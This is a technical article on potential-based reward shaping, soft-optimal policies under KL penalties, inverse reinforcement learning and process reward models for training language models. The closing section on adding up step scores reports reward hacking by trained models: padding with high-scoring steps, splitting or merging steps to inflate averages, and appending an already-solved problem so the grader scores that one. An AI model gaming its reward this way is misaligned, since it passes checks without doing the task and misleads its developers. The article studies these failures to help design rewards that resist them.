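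For text with γ = 1, there is also a shorter proof. The potential differences along a response add up to −Φ(prompt), so the expected reward of every policy falls by the same constant. *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this kind of argument to show that shaping preserves stochastic optimal policies when the goal is expected reward alone. The argument also extends to penalties on the distribution over whole responses that don't split into one term per token. The longer proof is still useful because it gives the values in every state, which algorithms that estimate values depend on.

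### Learning speed in mazes

The mazes in which Adamczyk and colleagues found faster convergence had two possible goals, in the bottom left and bottom right corners. The researchers solved the task for one goal and used its soft value function as the potential for the other. The discount factor was 0.99 and the penalty weight, in the notation used here, was 1/3. Using the known maze and rewards, they applied the soft Bellman equation to a table of values until the table stopped changing. They measured error as the largest change in any entry from one iteration to the next, averaged over 10 random starting tables.

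Besides the size of the maze, they varied the position of the wall that separates the two goals, for example placing it seven cells above them in an 11 by 11 maze. They used the wall's height as a proxy for how much the value functions of the two tasks overlap. Convergence was about equally fast at every height, so the saving did not depend on how similar the two tasks were, at least as measured by wall height.

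The theorem explains the speedup. If the unshaped calculation starts from a table Q₀ and the shaped one from Q₀ − Φ, the two tables still differ by exactly Φ after every iteration, by the same cancellation as in the proof. Shaping is therefore equivalent to adding Φ to the starting table of the original calculation. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits Wiewiora (2003) with showing that shaping amounts to a thoughtful initialization.

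A good starting table matters when the discount factor is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, each iteration is only guaranteed to shrink the largest error by 1%, so a tenfold reduction can take 229 iterations. A potential ten times closer to the solution than a random table can save about that many. The saving in the mazes came from solving a related task first, and the comparison leaves out the computation that took.

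### What happens when a condition fails

The table gives the soft-optimal policy of the four-response tree under each of four mistakes in applying the theorem. Every case uses a potential of 0.631, the uniform reference model and the same β as before.

| Reward | AC | AD | BC | BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct shaping | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Payment for A never taken back | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
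| γ = 0.9 in the shaping only | 0.488 | 0.163 | 0.174 | 0.174 |
| Truncated AD keeps its potential | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Potential attached to the choice of A | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Shaping can change the optimal policy if the potential is not zero at the end of a response. If A earns a shaping reward of 0.631 that is never subtracted later, AC has a total reward of 1.631 and AD of 0.631. Both weights double, so the four responses have weights 6, 2, 1 and 1, and probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. C is still three times as likely as D after A, but the probability of A has risen from 2/3 to 4/5. The same happens if the potential stays at 0.631 for the complete responses AC and AD, because the difference in potential at the last token is then zero.

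At γ = 1, a nonzero constant would also leave the soft-optimal policy unchanged, as long as it is the same for every complete response. With γ below 1, the constant's discounted value depends on the length of the response, so only zero leaves the policy unchanged. The thinking score in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* varies between complete responses. If two responses have the same outcome reward and the same probability under the reference model, a score difference of 0.1 makes one about 12% more likely than the other at the example's β.

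In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) train robots on tasks such as opening a drawer, with a reward of 1 for success. A small vision-language model compares pairs of camera images, and a second network learns a score from these comparisons, which serves as the potential. They set the potential to zero in every terminal state, citing Grześ (2017) for the rule that this is necessary when episodes are finite. They also cap it at 0.9 elsewhere, so that the last step always has a positive reward after the potential is subtracted. The cap gives the robot an incentive to finish while it is still learning. The theorem doesn't need the cap, and the −0.631 for D after A does no harm in the tree.

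A bonus that was not designed as a potential can still leave the optimal policy unchanged if it is subtracted later. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, PBIM, which adds each bonus as it arises and subtracts the accumulated total at the last step. The paper cites a guarantee for hard-optimal policies. For text, the guarantee extends to soft-optimal policies whenever each bonus depends only on the text so far. The state contains all of that text, so the running sum of bonuses is a function of the state and therefore a potential, which the final subtraction sets to zero.

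Forbes and colleagues found that preserving the optimal policy did not make it easier to find. They tested PBIM and two other optimality-preserving methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards. None outperformed an agent that kept its exploration bonus, even though that bonus can change the optimal policy. Similarly, for a response of thousands of tokens, a single large deduction at the end brings back the problem that step rewards were meant to solve.

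**Two different discount factors.** A developer might copy the shaping formula with a γ of 0.9 or 0.99 from another application into an undiscounted run. In the tree, the payment for A is then 0.9 · 0.631 = 0.568, while the deduction is still 0.631. AC and AD each lose 0.063 and the probability of AC falls from 0.500 to 0.488. In general, an undiscounted run with shaping factor γ adds

−Φ(prompt) − (1 − γ) · (sum of the potentials of all intermediate states)

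to the total reward of a response. The second term grows with length. If the potential averages 0.5 and γ is 0.99, a response of 100 tokens loses about 0.5 and one of 1,000 tokens loses about 5, which is far more than a correct answer earns. With the β of the example, the difference of 4.5 makes the longer response about 140 times less likely relative to the shorter one. A positive potential therefore favours short responses, and a negative one favours long ones.

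Leaving out the discount factor can change the optimal policy. In a run with a discount factor of 0.9, the optimal probability of AC is 0.488, and shaping with Φ(s′) − Φ(s) raises it to 0.500. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* does not claim that its language-model-written rewards preserve the optimal policy, because they lacked the discount correction.

*Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using a learned model of response length as a potential, and assumes that the return and the shaping use the same discount factor. It also assumes a fixed potential, which matters for the optimizer. The paper argues that such shaping does not directly reward short outputs. This is true only if the two discount factors are equal, because otherwise the extra term in the total depends on length.

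**Truncated responses.** Some responses reach the length limit before they are finished. Suppose C ends a response and D does not, so a limit of two tokens cuts off AD and BD. The potential function may still rate the unfinished text AD as promising, say 0.631. If the code treats AD as an ordinary intermediate state, it adds Φ(AD) − Φ(A) = 0 for the last token, and AD keeps the 0.631 it received for the first token. The weights of AC, AD, BC and BD become 3, 2, 1 and 1. AD rises from 0.167 to 0.286 and AC falls to 0.429, so the model learns to write promising text that never reaches an answer.

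The simplest remedy is to set the potential to zero at the last token, whether the model ended the response or reached the length limit. Step rewards are often computed after the whole response is available, when the last token is known. The shaping terms then sum to −Φ(prompt) for every response. Some algorithms instead treat truncation as an interruption and add an estimate of the unfinished text's remaining value. With these algorithms, the potential at the last token can stay nonzero if the estimate comes from the shaped run, because the estimate is then lower by the same Φ.

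If response length is unlimited, the proof can fail at γ = 1 even when complete responses have zero potential, because a policy that never finishes a response never reaches the state where the remaining potential is deducted. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, this problem disappears because the discounted value of any remaining potential shrinks to zero.

**Potentials that depend on the action.** Wiewiora (2003) extended shaping to potentials Φ(s, a) that depend on both the state and the action about to be taken. The added reward is then γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* notes that the potential must be added back to the learned values to preserve the optimal policy. This is because Q now falls by Φ(s, a), which differs between actions and so no longer factors out of the proof's sum over actions.

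In the tree, let Φ(prompt, A) = 0.631 and all other potentials be zero. Writing A immediately lowers the total reward by 0.631, and no later step restores it. The weights are 3/2, 1/2, 1 and 1, and the probability of AC falls to 0.375. The potential was meant to encourage A, but A is now only as likely as B. Multiplying the weight of A by exp(0.631/β) = 2 restores the correct policy.

For language models there is little reason to take this risk. The state after a token A already contains A, so a score for the text including A is an ordinary potential of the next state. The error arises when the code scores a token before adding it to the state, for example because of an off-by-one index.

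Forbes and colleagues go further and let the whole return from the bonuses depend on the agent's actions. Their method, ADOPS, adjusts a bonus only when it would make a worse action look better than the best one, or make the best action look worse than another. That preserves the hard-optimal policies but not the soft-optimal one. Suppose D after A earns a bonus of 0.5. C is still better by 0.5, so ADOPS leaves the bonus alone and the hard-optimal policy still writes AC every time. But the soft-optimal probability of AC drops from 0.500 to 0.446, and that of AD rises from 0.167 to 0.257.

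## Which reward changes are harmless and which are not

Adding potential differences to the reward leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged. For text, these are the only reward changes that do so. The proof of this second claim comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an agent's behaviour, because the shaping theorem alone does not establish it. In that field, it is known exactly which rewards could have produced a given soft-optimal policy.

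### All the rewards behind one policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, start from a policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and hold β, the discount factor and the transitions fixed. They then choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value:

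r(s, a) = β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s)

E is the average over the possible next states s′. Cao and colleagues prove this for an entropy bonus, where the logarithm contains only π(a|s). Adamczyk and colleagues give the version with a reference model. For text, v must be zero for complete responses, because no reward follows them.

One half of the proof follows from rearranging the soft Bellman equations. The optimal policy satisfies Q*(s, a) = β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + V*(s), and Q*(s, a) also equals r(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)]. Solving for r gives the formula with v = V*, so every reward that makes π optimal has this form.

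For the other half, choose any v and define r by the formula. Then r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] equals β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + v(s), and the sum in the soft Bellman equation becomes

Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp((r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)])/β) = exp(v(s)/β) Σ_a π(a|s) = exp(v(s)/β).

So v solves the soft Bellman equations. These have only one solution, so v is the soft value and π is the soft-optimal policy.

In the four-response tree, the model makes a choice at the prompt, after A and after B. Assigning any number to each of these three states gives a reward whose soft-optimal policy writes AC half the time. The table lists five such rewards.

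| v at prompt, after A, after B | A | B | C after A | D after A | C or D after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.369, 0.631, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.631, −0.369, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.119, 0.131, 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.262 | −0.369 | 0.369 | −0.631 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.262 | −1.369 | 0.369 | −0.631 | 1 |

The top row is the outcome reward alone. The second row subtracts 1 at the token that makes the correct answer unreachable, and the middle row is the outcome reward shaped by the chance that a random continuation is correct. With v = 0 everywhere, each token's reward is its soft advantage. The last row gives a reward of 1 for any token after B, but offsets it by subtracting 1 more for B itself.

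These rewards belong to one reward equivalence class, the set of all reward functions with the same soft-optimal policy. Cao and colleagues measure the size of this class by counting free numbers. With n states and k actions in each, a reward consists of nk numbers. A policy has n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one per state. The tree has six token rewards and three independent probabilities, so three numbers are free: v(A), v(B) and v(prompt). Changing v(A) or v(B) moves reward between the first and second token, and changing v(prompt) adds the same amount to every response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the policy fixes all but one of the 50,000 rewards in each state.

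### The converse of the shaping theorem

Suppose two rewards r and r′ have the same soft-optimal policy, with soft values V* and V′*. Write the formula for each and subtract. The logarithms cancel, and what remains is

r′(s, a) − r(s, a) = γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), with Φ = V* − V′*.

The two rewards therefore differ by a potential difference, where the potential Φ is the amount by which the soft value fell. Φ is zero for a complete response because both soft values are zero there. Together with the shaping theorem, this means that two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy if and only if they differ by a potential difference.

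Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, states the result in this form and credits it to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues. Economists had modeled people as choosing the option with the highest value plus a random shock. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities match those of an agent with an entropy bonus, so a result about one model holds for the other.

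The condition does not depend on β or the reference model, so a change to the step rewards that is harmless in one run is harmless in every run with the same discount factor and transitions, as long as the reference model gives every token nonzero probability. Halving β changes the optimal policy, but the developer does not have to check the step rewards again.

Cao and colleagues' main theorem and Kang's version assume a discount factor below 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the equivalence for episodes of limited length without discounting, which is the usual case for text, and allow infinitely many states and actions. They add the exception that a reward can change in any way at points the optimal policy reaches with probability zero. Under a KL penalty, these are the tokens and texts that the reference model cannot produce.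 If a run blocks certain tokens, for example to enforce a file format, the rewards for those tokens don't affect the optimal policy.

The exception is larger for regularizers that let the optimal policy give a token zero probability. With the Tsallis bonus from the previous section and β at 0.5 or less, the optimal policy gives D zero probability after A. Lowering D's reward there from 0 to −5 leaves the policy unchanged, although the change is not a potential difference. The shaping theorem holds for this regularizer, but its converse does not.

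### Changes that only the hard optimum tolerates

Suppose B earns a bonus of 0.631 that no later step cancels. The totals are 1 for AC, 0 for AD, and 0.631 each for BC and BD. AC still has the highest total, so the hard-optimal policy still writes it every time. The weights for the soft optimum are 3, 1, 2 and 2, so the probability of AC falls from 0.500 to 0.375, and the probabilities of BC and BD each rise from 0.167 to 0.250.

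In the example, the hard optimum stays the same as long as no wrong response's total reward rises by 1 or more relative to AC's. The soft optimum stays the same only if all four totals change by exactly the same amount, so small random errors in the step rewards will almost certainly change it while leaving the hard optimum unchanged. Any change that preserves the soft optimum is a potential difference, so it preserves the hard optimum too.

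Cao and colleagues also describe this looseness, showing that the behavior of an agent that only maximizes reward reveals very little about that reward. A constant reward makes every action optimal, and any reward that is positive for the chosen action and zero for the rest also explains the choice.

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant c separates the two optima in a more common way. The regularized objective becomes

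c · (expected reward) − β · KL = c · (expected reward − (β/c) · KL).

Rescaling the reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c, because the factor c in front does not affect which policy is best. In the example, the probability of AC is 3^c/(3^c + 3), which is 0.366 for c = 1/2, 0.750 for c = 2 and 0.964 for c = 4. Gleave and Toyer list scale and potential shaping as differences that never change the optimal policy, but they mean the hard optimum.

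Changing a grader's marks from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 rescales the reward, which can be easy to miss. Each response's reward goes from R to 2R − 1. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change the optimal policy, but the developer has to double β to offset the factor of 2. At a fixed β, rescaling leaves the soft optimum unchanged only if that optimum is the reference model itself. This is because multiplying a reward r by c ≠ 1 adds (c − 1)r, which must be a potential difference to leave the optimum unchanged, and then r is a potential difference too.

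For the same reason, an observer who does not know β cannot tell from a policy whether the reward is 2 at one β or 1 at half that β. Cao and colleagues assume that β is known, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) fixes β at 1 and absorbs the scale into the reward.

### Random next states and an apparent disagreement

Adamczyk and colleagues, citing Cao and colleagues, write that any added reward that leaves the optimal policy unchanged must have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). But Cao and colleagues write that potentials "do not describe the space of all rewards" behind a policy when the transitions are fixed. Both claims can be right because they concern different optima, and the form of the reward also matters.

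| Statement | Optimum | Transitions | Reward depends on | Are potentials the only harmless changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues' converse | hard | unknown | s, a, s′ | yes, along with positive rescaling |
| Cao and colleagues' remark | hard | fixed | s, a, s′ | no |
| Cao and colleagues' theorem | soft | fixed | s, a | yes, averaged over next states |
| Adamczyk and colleagues' claim | soft | fixed | s, a, s′ | only if each action has a single possible next state |

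Cao and colleagues make their remark right after describing the 1999 theorem, which concerns the hard optimum. The bonus for B illustrates their point, because it preserves the hard optimum of this tree without being a potential difference. Ng and colleagues' converse excludes such bonuses only because it requires the policy to stay optimal in every environment. In another environment, B might lead to a response worth 0.9, and the bonus would then make B beat AC.

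The last row of the table is wrong when the next state is random. Suppose that writing A calls a tool, which returns x or y with probability 1/2 each, and that the model then chooses between C and D as before. Adding a reward of 0.5 when the tool returns x and −0.5 when it returns y leaves the soft Bellman equations and the optimal policy unchanged, because the average added reward is zero and the policy cannot influence the output. But this reward is not a potential difference, since a potential-based reward would have to cancel the 0.5 later in the response.

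Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing a reward that depends on the next state with its average over next states. This loses nothing when the transitions are fixed, but a claim about the averaged reward does not carry over to the original one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lets the reward depend on the next state, which reveals structure that Cao and colleagues' analysis leaves out. The correct condition for leaving the soft optimum unchanged is that the added reward, averaged over next states, equals γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s). If an action has m possible next states, the added reward can vary across them in m − 1 independent ways without changing this average.

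Moving reward in this way is riskier than using a potential, which would remain harmless if the tool were updated. If an update makes the tool return x 80% of the time, the same reward averages 0.5 · 0.8 − 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.3 for writing A, and the probability of AC rises from 0.500 to 0.552. For text without tools, transitions are deterministic, so potentials are the only harmless changes and Adamczyk and colleagues' claim holds as written.

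### A test for step rewards

For text with γ = 1, step rewards affect the optimal policy only through their total over each response. Let δ(y) be this total for response y. The soft optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β), so adding the step rewards multiplies the weight of y by exp(δ(y)/β). Normalization cancels this factor if and only if it is the same for every response to the prompt. Step rewards are therefore harmless exactly when their total depends only on the prompt.

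Because a state contains all the text so far, any step reward over partial responses can be written as a difference of potentials, unless the potential must be zero at the end. Writing a reward in this form is therefore not enough to show that it is harmless. Summing the step rewards along the response shows whether the potential is zero at the end.

The table applies the test to four step rewards in the example.

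| Added step reward | Total for AC | AD | BC | BD | Soft-optimal probability of AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.631 for A, taken back at the next token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 for every token | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.500 |
| 0.631 for B | 0 | 0 | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.375 |
| −0.631 for the first wrong token | 0 | −0.631 | −0.631 | −0.631 | 0.667 |

The per-token bonus is harmless in the example only because all four responses have two tokens. Cao and colleagues note that adding a constant to the reward does not change the policy, but their process never ends, so every trajectory collects the same discounted sum of that constant. Real responses differ in length, and a bonus of 0.01 per token gives a response of 1,000 tokens 9 more reward than a response of 100 tokens. At the example's β, this multiplies the longer response's probability relative to the shorter one's by 3⁹, or 19,683.

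A step-by-step checker can supply the penalty for the first wrong token. Every wrong response incurs this penalty exactly once, so the reward gap between right and wrong answers grows from 1 to 1.631. This has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying the outcome reward by 1.631. The optimal policy is then correct two times out of three instead of half the time. Many developers might welcome that change, but they could get the same optimum by lowering β. They can keep the original optimum and still give the feedback early by lowering the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.369, which brings the gap back to 1.

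The constant added to the reward may differ from prompt to prompt. The KL-regularized optimum has a separate distribution and normalizing constant for each prompt, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt and subtracting 3 from the reward of every response to another leaves it unchanged. Subtracting each prompt's average reward is therefore harmless, but dividing by each prompt's standard deviation is not, because it gives every prompt a different effective β.

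A developer can sample several responses to each prompt, add up all the rewards except the outcome reward, and compare the totals within each prompt. Two unequal totals prove that the soft optimum has moved. Equal totals are only evidence that it hasn't, since an unsampled response might differ, so it is worth checking rare cases such as truncated responses. When γ is below 1, the same test applies to the discounted sum. When tools return random outputs, equal totals across all possible responses and outputs still guarantee that a step reward is harmless, but unequal totals no longer prove that it does harm, as the earlier example with outputs x and y showed.

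Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's results give a version of the test for a reward that is a weighted sum of several scores, such as one for correctness, one for style and one for each verified step. A change to the weights leaves the soft-optimal policy the same exactly when the best regularized return has zero curvature in the direction of that change. The directions with zero curvature do not depend on the current weights. For text, the curvature is the variance of the total reward the change adds among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. It is zero exactly when the added total depends only on the prompt.

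### What a policy reveals about its reward

The equivalence class also limits what anyone can infer from a trained policy. For text with γ = 1, the policy and its reference model determine the difference in total reward between two responses to the same prompt:

R(y) − R(y′) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log(π*(y′)/π_ref(y′)).

In the example, AC is three times as likely as AD under the policy and equally likely under the reference model, so their rewards differ by β ln 3 = 1. We can't tell from the policy at which token the model received the extra reward, or whether rewards are higher for one prompt than for another.

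Recent work on identifiability confirms this ambiguity in more general settings and looks for ways to choose one reward from the class. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same formula for continuous states and select one reward by a least-squares rule. They note that this rule picks a representative without removing the ambiguity.

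Kang describes an older solution from economics, which fixes the reward of one action in every state. In a well-known model of when to replace a bus engine, this anchor is the decision to replace it, because the cost of a new engine is known. Once the anchors are fixed, the policy determines all other rewards. If B and D have reward 0 in the four-response tree, the only compatible reward is 1 for C after A and 0 everywhere else. If A and C have reward 0 instead, the only compatible reward is −1 for B and −1 for D after A. Both choices produce the same policy, though a reader could take the first for a reward for success and the second for a punishment for failure.

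*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* replaces the single anchor with an average. The developer chooses a distribution over actions in each state and fixes the average reward under it. If the distribution is the uniform reference model and the average is zero, the tree's rewards are 0.25 for A, −0.25 for B, 0.5 for C after A and −0.5 for D after A. These rewards equal the outcome reward shaped by the reference model's chance of success.

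The same paper proves that all rewards in a class assign the same difference in expected reward to any two policies if the transitions and discount factor stay the same. In the example, always writing AC beats the reference model by 0.75 under every reward in the class. The choice of reward within the class matters only for predicting behaviour under new transitions or a new discount factor, or for interpreting the individual numbers.

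Another approach restricts the form of the reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, as Kang describes it, learns a score made of a reward that depends only on the state plus a potential difference, and training is meant to separate the two. Kang shows that this works only under strict conditions, including deterministic transitions and enough connections between states. Text meets the first condition but not the second. A state already contains the last token, so a reward for the state can express any reward for the token that led there. For example, adding 0.3 to the reward for reaching A and subtracting it from the rewards for both AC and AD leaves the policy the same, and the original and changed rewards both depend only on the state. Cao and colleagues also show that a reward that does not vary over time may be identifiable from episodes of limited length, but only if every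 state is reachable after the same number of steps. Text cannot meet this condition because each state has a fixed length.

A second environment or discount factor gives more information about the reward. Cao and colleagues consider two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transitions. Each policy gives a formula for the reward with its own unknown v, and the two formulas must agree for every state and action. With many actions, this gives far more equations than unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the only freedom left is a constant added to every reward. The tool with outputs x and y is a simple example of how changing the transitions can reveal more. The reward attached to the outputs has no effect on the policy when they are equally likely, but gives A an extra 0.3 when x has probability 0.8.

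Rewards that are equivalent at γ = 1 can produce different policies at another discount factor. At γ = 1, the outcome reward and the reward with −1 for B and −1 for D after A both give AC a probability of 0.500. At γ = 1/2, the outcome reward gives 0.439, as calculated earlier, while the other reward gives 0.533 because its penalty for B comes at the first step and is not discounted.

Two discount factors still do not determine every reward in the tree. Two of the three free numbers remain free because, when every response has two tokens, adding one constant to the rewards of all first tokens and another to those of all second tokens does not change the policy at any discount. The method also needs discount factors that are far apart. Cao and colleagues warn that its stability depends on how well conditioned the equations are, meaning how little a small error in the estimated policies changes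 the solution. With γ = 0.99 in place of 1/2, the two rewards give AC probabilities of 0.499 and 0.501, and telling them apart would take hundreds of thousands of sampled responses.

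## Measuring how far an inexact step reward moves the policy

If the step rewards add up to different totals for different responses to the same prompt, the soft-optimal policy changes. The size of the change depends on how far apart the totals are and on β, so a difference that hardly matters at one β can dominate training at another.

### The reweighting factor and its bound

Let p*(y) be the soft-optimal probability of response y under the original reward, and let δ(y) be the total that the step rewards add to it. With γ = 1 and deterministic transitions, the new optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) exp((R(y) + δ(y))/β). The part without δ is proportional to p*(y), so

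p′(y) = p*(y) exp(δ(y)/β)/M, with M = Σ_y p*(y) exp(δ(y)/β).

Each response's probability is multiplied by a reweighting factor, exp(δ(y)/β), and dividing by M makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. In logarithms,

log p′(y) − log p*(y) = δ(y)/β − log M.

M is an average of the reweighting factors, so log M lies between the smallest and largest values of δ/β. Each response's log-probability therefore changes by at most (max δ − min δ)/β, where the maximum and minimum are over all responses to the prompt that the reference model can generate. The same bound applies to the change in the log-odds of any group of responses, such as all the correct ones or all those longer than 1,000 tokens.

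In the four-response tree, a bonus of 0.631 for B gives BC and BD a factor of 2 and AC and AD a factor of 1. M is 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 2 = 4/3, so BC and BD become 1.5 times as likely and AC and AD 0.75 times as likely. The bound allows a change of up to a factor of 2. A response comes close to the bound when the step rewards favour it and it was rare before. If B had probability 1% instead of 1/3, the same bonus would make it 1.98 times as likely.

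An inexact step reward can change the policy's probabilities a lot while lowering its score on the original objective only slightly, so a developer who watches only the average score could easily miss the change. A policy's original score falls short of the optimum by β times its KL divergence from p*, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds this loss by (max δ − min δ)²/(8β). In the tree, the bonus for B lowers the score from 0.369 to 0.315, a loss of 0.054, and the bound is 0.055. At β = 0.05, totals that differ by 0.1 can make one response 7.4 times as likely relative to another, but the loss is at most 0.025.

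A developer who has a model trained on the outcome reward can estimate the shift without another training run. The developer samples responses from the model, weights each by exp(δ(y)/β), and compares the weighted and unweighted averages of any quantity, such as accuracy or length. The estimate is reliable only if the weights are of similar size. If one response in a thousand has a weight of 22,000, a few samples determine the result.

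### Why a small β makes small errors large

At the example's β of 0.910, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies a response's relative probability by 1.12. At β = 0.05, the value Lambert reports for the open-instruct code, the same difference multiplies it by e² ≈ 7.4. A bonus of 0.001 per token is small beside an outcome reward of 1, but over 500 extra tokens it adds 0.5, which at β = 0.05 multiplies the relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

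Only the reference model's preferences counteract the bonus. Suppose there is no outcome reward and the reference model ends its response with the same probability at every token. The bonus of 0.001 makes each further token 2% more attractive. This outweighs the reference model's tendency to stop if its chance of stopping at each token is below about 2%, which corresponds to an average response longer than about 50 tokens. The optimal policy then writes up to the length limit. A penalty of 0.001 per token instead cuts an average length of 500 tokens to 46. Real models do not stop at a constant rate, but these figures show why a per-token term has to be tiny when β is small.

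As β approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. At β = 0, correct responses usually tie, and any difference in their step rewards then determines which one the optimal policy produces.

### Discounted rewards and random transitions

The formula for whole responses fails when γ is below 1 or when a tool returns random outputs. Adamczyk and colleagues give a general form that works state by state. Let κ be the new reward minus the old one, and define

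K*(s, a) = E[κ(s, a, s′) + γV_K(s′)]

V_K(s) = β log Σ_a π*(a|s) exp(K*(s, a)/β).

These are soft Bellman equations with κ as the reward and the old optimal policy π* as the reference model. Their solution K* is called a correction function, because the new soft values are Q* + K* and V* + V_K, and the new optimal policy is

π′*(a|s) = π*(a|s) exp((K*(s, a) − V_K(s))/β).

To see why, recall that the old optimum satisfies π_ref(a|s) exp(Q*(s, a)/β) = π*(a|s) exp(V*(s)/β). Putting Q* + K* into the sum that defines the new soft value gives

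β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp((Q*(s, a) + K*(s, a))/β) = V*(s) + β log Σ_a π*(a|s) exp(K*(s, a)/β),

which is V*(s) + V_K(s). If κ is a potential difference, K*(s, a) equals −Φ(s) for every action, so the policy stays the same. For text with γ = 1, exp(V_K/β) at the prompt is the M of the previous formula.

Under a discount, the timing of an uncancelled bonus matters as well as its size. At γ = 1/2, the optimal policy in the tree writes A with probability 0.586. A bonus of 0.631 for B gives K*(prompt, B) = 0.631, which doubles B's weight and lowers the probability of A to 0.414. If the same bonus comes one token later, for either token after B, K*(prompt, B) is only 0.316. B's weight then rises by a factor of √2, and the probability of A is exactly 1/2.

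Discounting also limits how far the policy can move over long responses. If κ is between 0 and ε at each step, K* is between 0 and ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.001 per token, γ = 0.99 and β = 0.05, no token's log-probability moves by more than 2, however long the response. Adamczyk and colleagues also show that an algorithm can learn K* by relabelling the rewards in data collected for the old task.

### Adding up step scores

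A process reward model is a network that scores individual reasoning steps, usually for correctness. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system, Math-Shepherd, that passed each step's score to PPO as a reward. PPO then trains the policy to increase the sum of these scores, which depends on how many steps a response contains.

Suppose two responses have the same final answer. The short one has 10 steps with a score of 0.9 each and takes 250 tokens. The long one adds 20 trivial steps that score 0.99 each and take another 500 tokens. The table gives the factor by which each reward multiplies the long response's probability relative to the short one's.

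| Step reward | Short | Long | Factor at β = 0.910 | Factor at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 9.0 | 28.8 | 2.8 billion | 10¹⁷² |
| Sum of log scores | −1.054 | −1.255 | 0.80 | 0.018 |
| Average score | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 3.3 |
| Minimum score | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 per token | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 22,000 |

A sum of positive scores favours padding so strongly that no realistic reference model could counteract it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead defines the step reward as the log of the estimated probability that a step is correct, which is never positive, so extra steps cannot raise the total. If each estimate assumes that the earlier steps were correct, the sum is the log of the probability that the whole chain is correct. With β = 1 and no outcome reward, the optimal policy is then the reference model conditioned on every step being correct. At β = 0.05,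 the policy weights each chain by the 20th power of its probability of being correct, so a chain that is 90% likely to be correct keeps only 12% of its weight.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compares training on the sum of step rewards with training on their minimum. The rewards came from a process reward model trained on human labels of reasoning steps, and were used to train three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. With the sum, training collapsed at the start. In one example, a response has three steps of thinking aloud followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. The thinking steps had positive scores and the wrong steps negative ones, so the update made thinking more likely and solving less likely, and the model learned to write only the thinking steps. The reweighting formula predicts this shift, because a response that stops after the thinking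 steps has a higher total than one that goes on to make mistakes. The paper's credit calculation includes a KL term, so a KL penalty alone does not prevent this failure.

With the minimum, the models performed about as well as those trained on verified answers, after 30% as many training steps. The minimum limits the damage because it keeps a response's total within the range of a single score. That range can still be too wide for a small β, since scores between 0 and 1 can shift the policy by factors of up to e²⁰ at β = 0.05. A further step can lower the minimum but never raise it, which favours short responses. Cheng and colleagues observed responses with one step or none, and changed the baseline they subtract from the scores to counter this. Supplementing the process rewards with 10% verified rewards reduced hacking further and gave their best model, which averaged 53.3% accuracy on five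 benchmarks.

An average step score does not grow with the number of steps, but a model can still manipulate it by changing what counts as a step. *ScalePRM* (2025) gave this average 40% of the reward, and the model split simple operations into many small correct steps. In the table's example, a 40% weight would reduce the advantage of padding from 0.06 to 0.024, which at β = 0.05 would still multiply the odds of padding by 1.6. When another version divided the reward for each correct step by the number of steps, the models put the whole solution into one step to score a perfect 1/1.

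A third exploit worked regardless of how the scores were combined. When the output format was unrestricted, models appended a problem they had already solved, and the reward model graded that one instead. Training reward was at its maximum, while test accuracy was close to zero.

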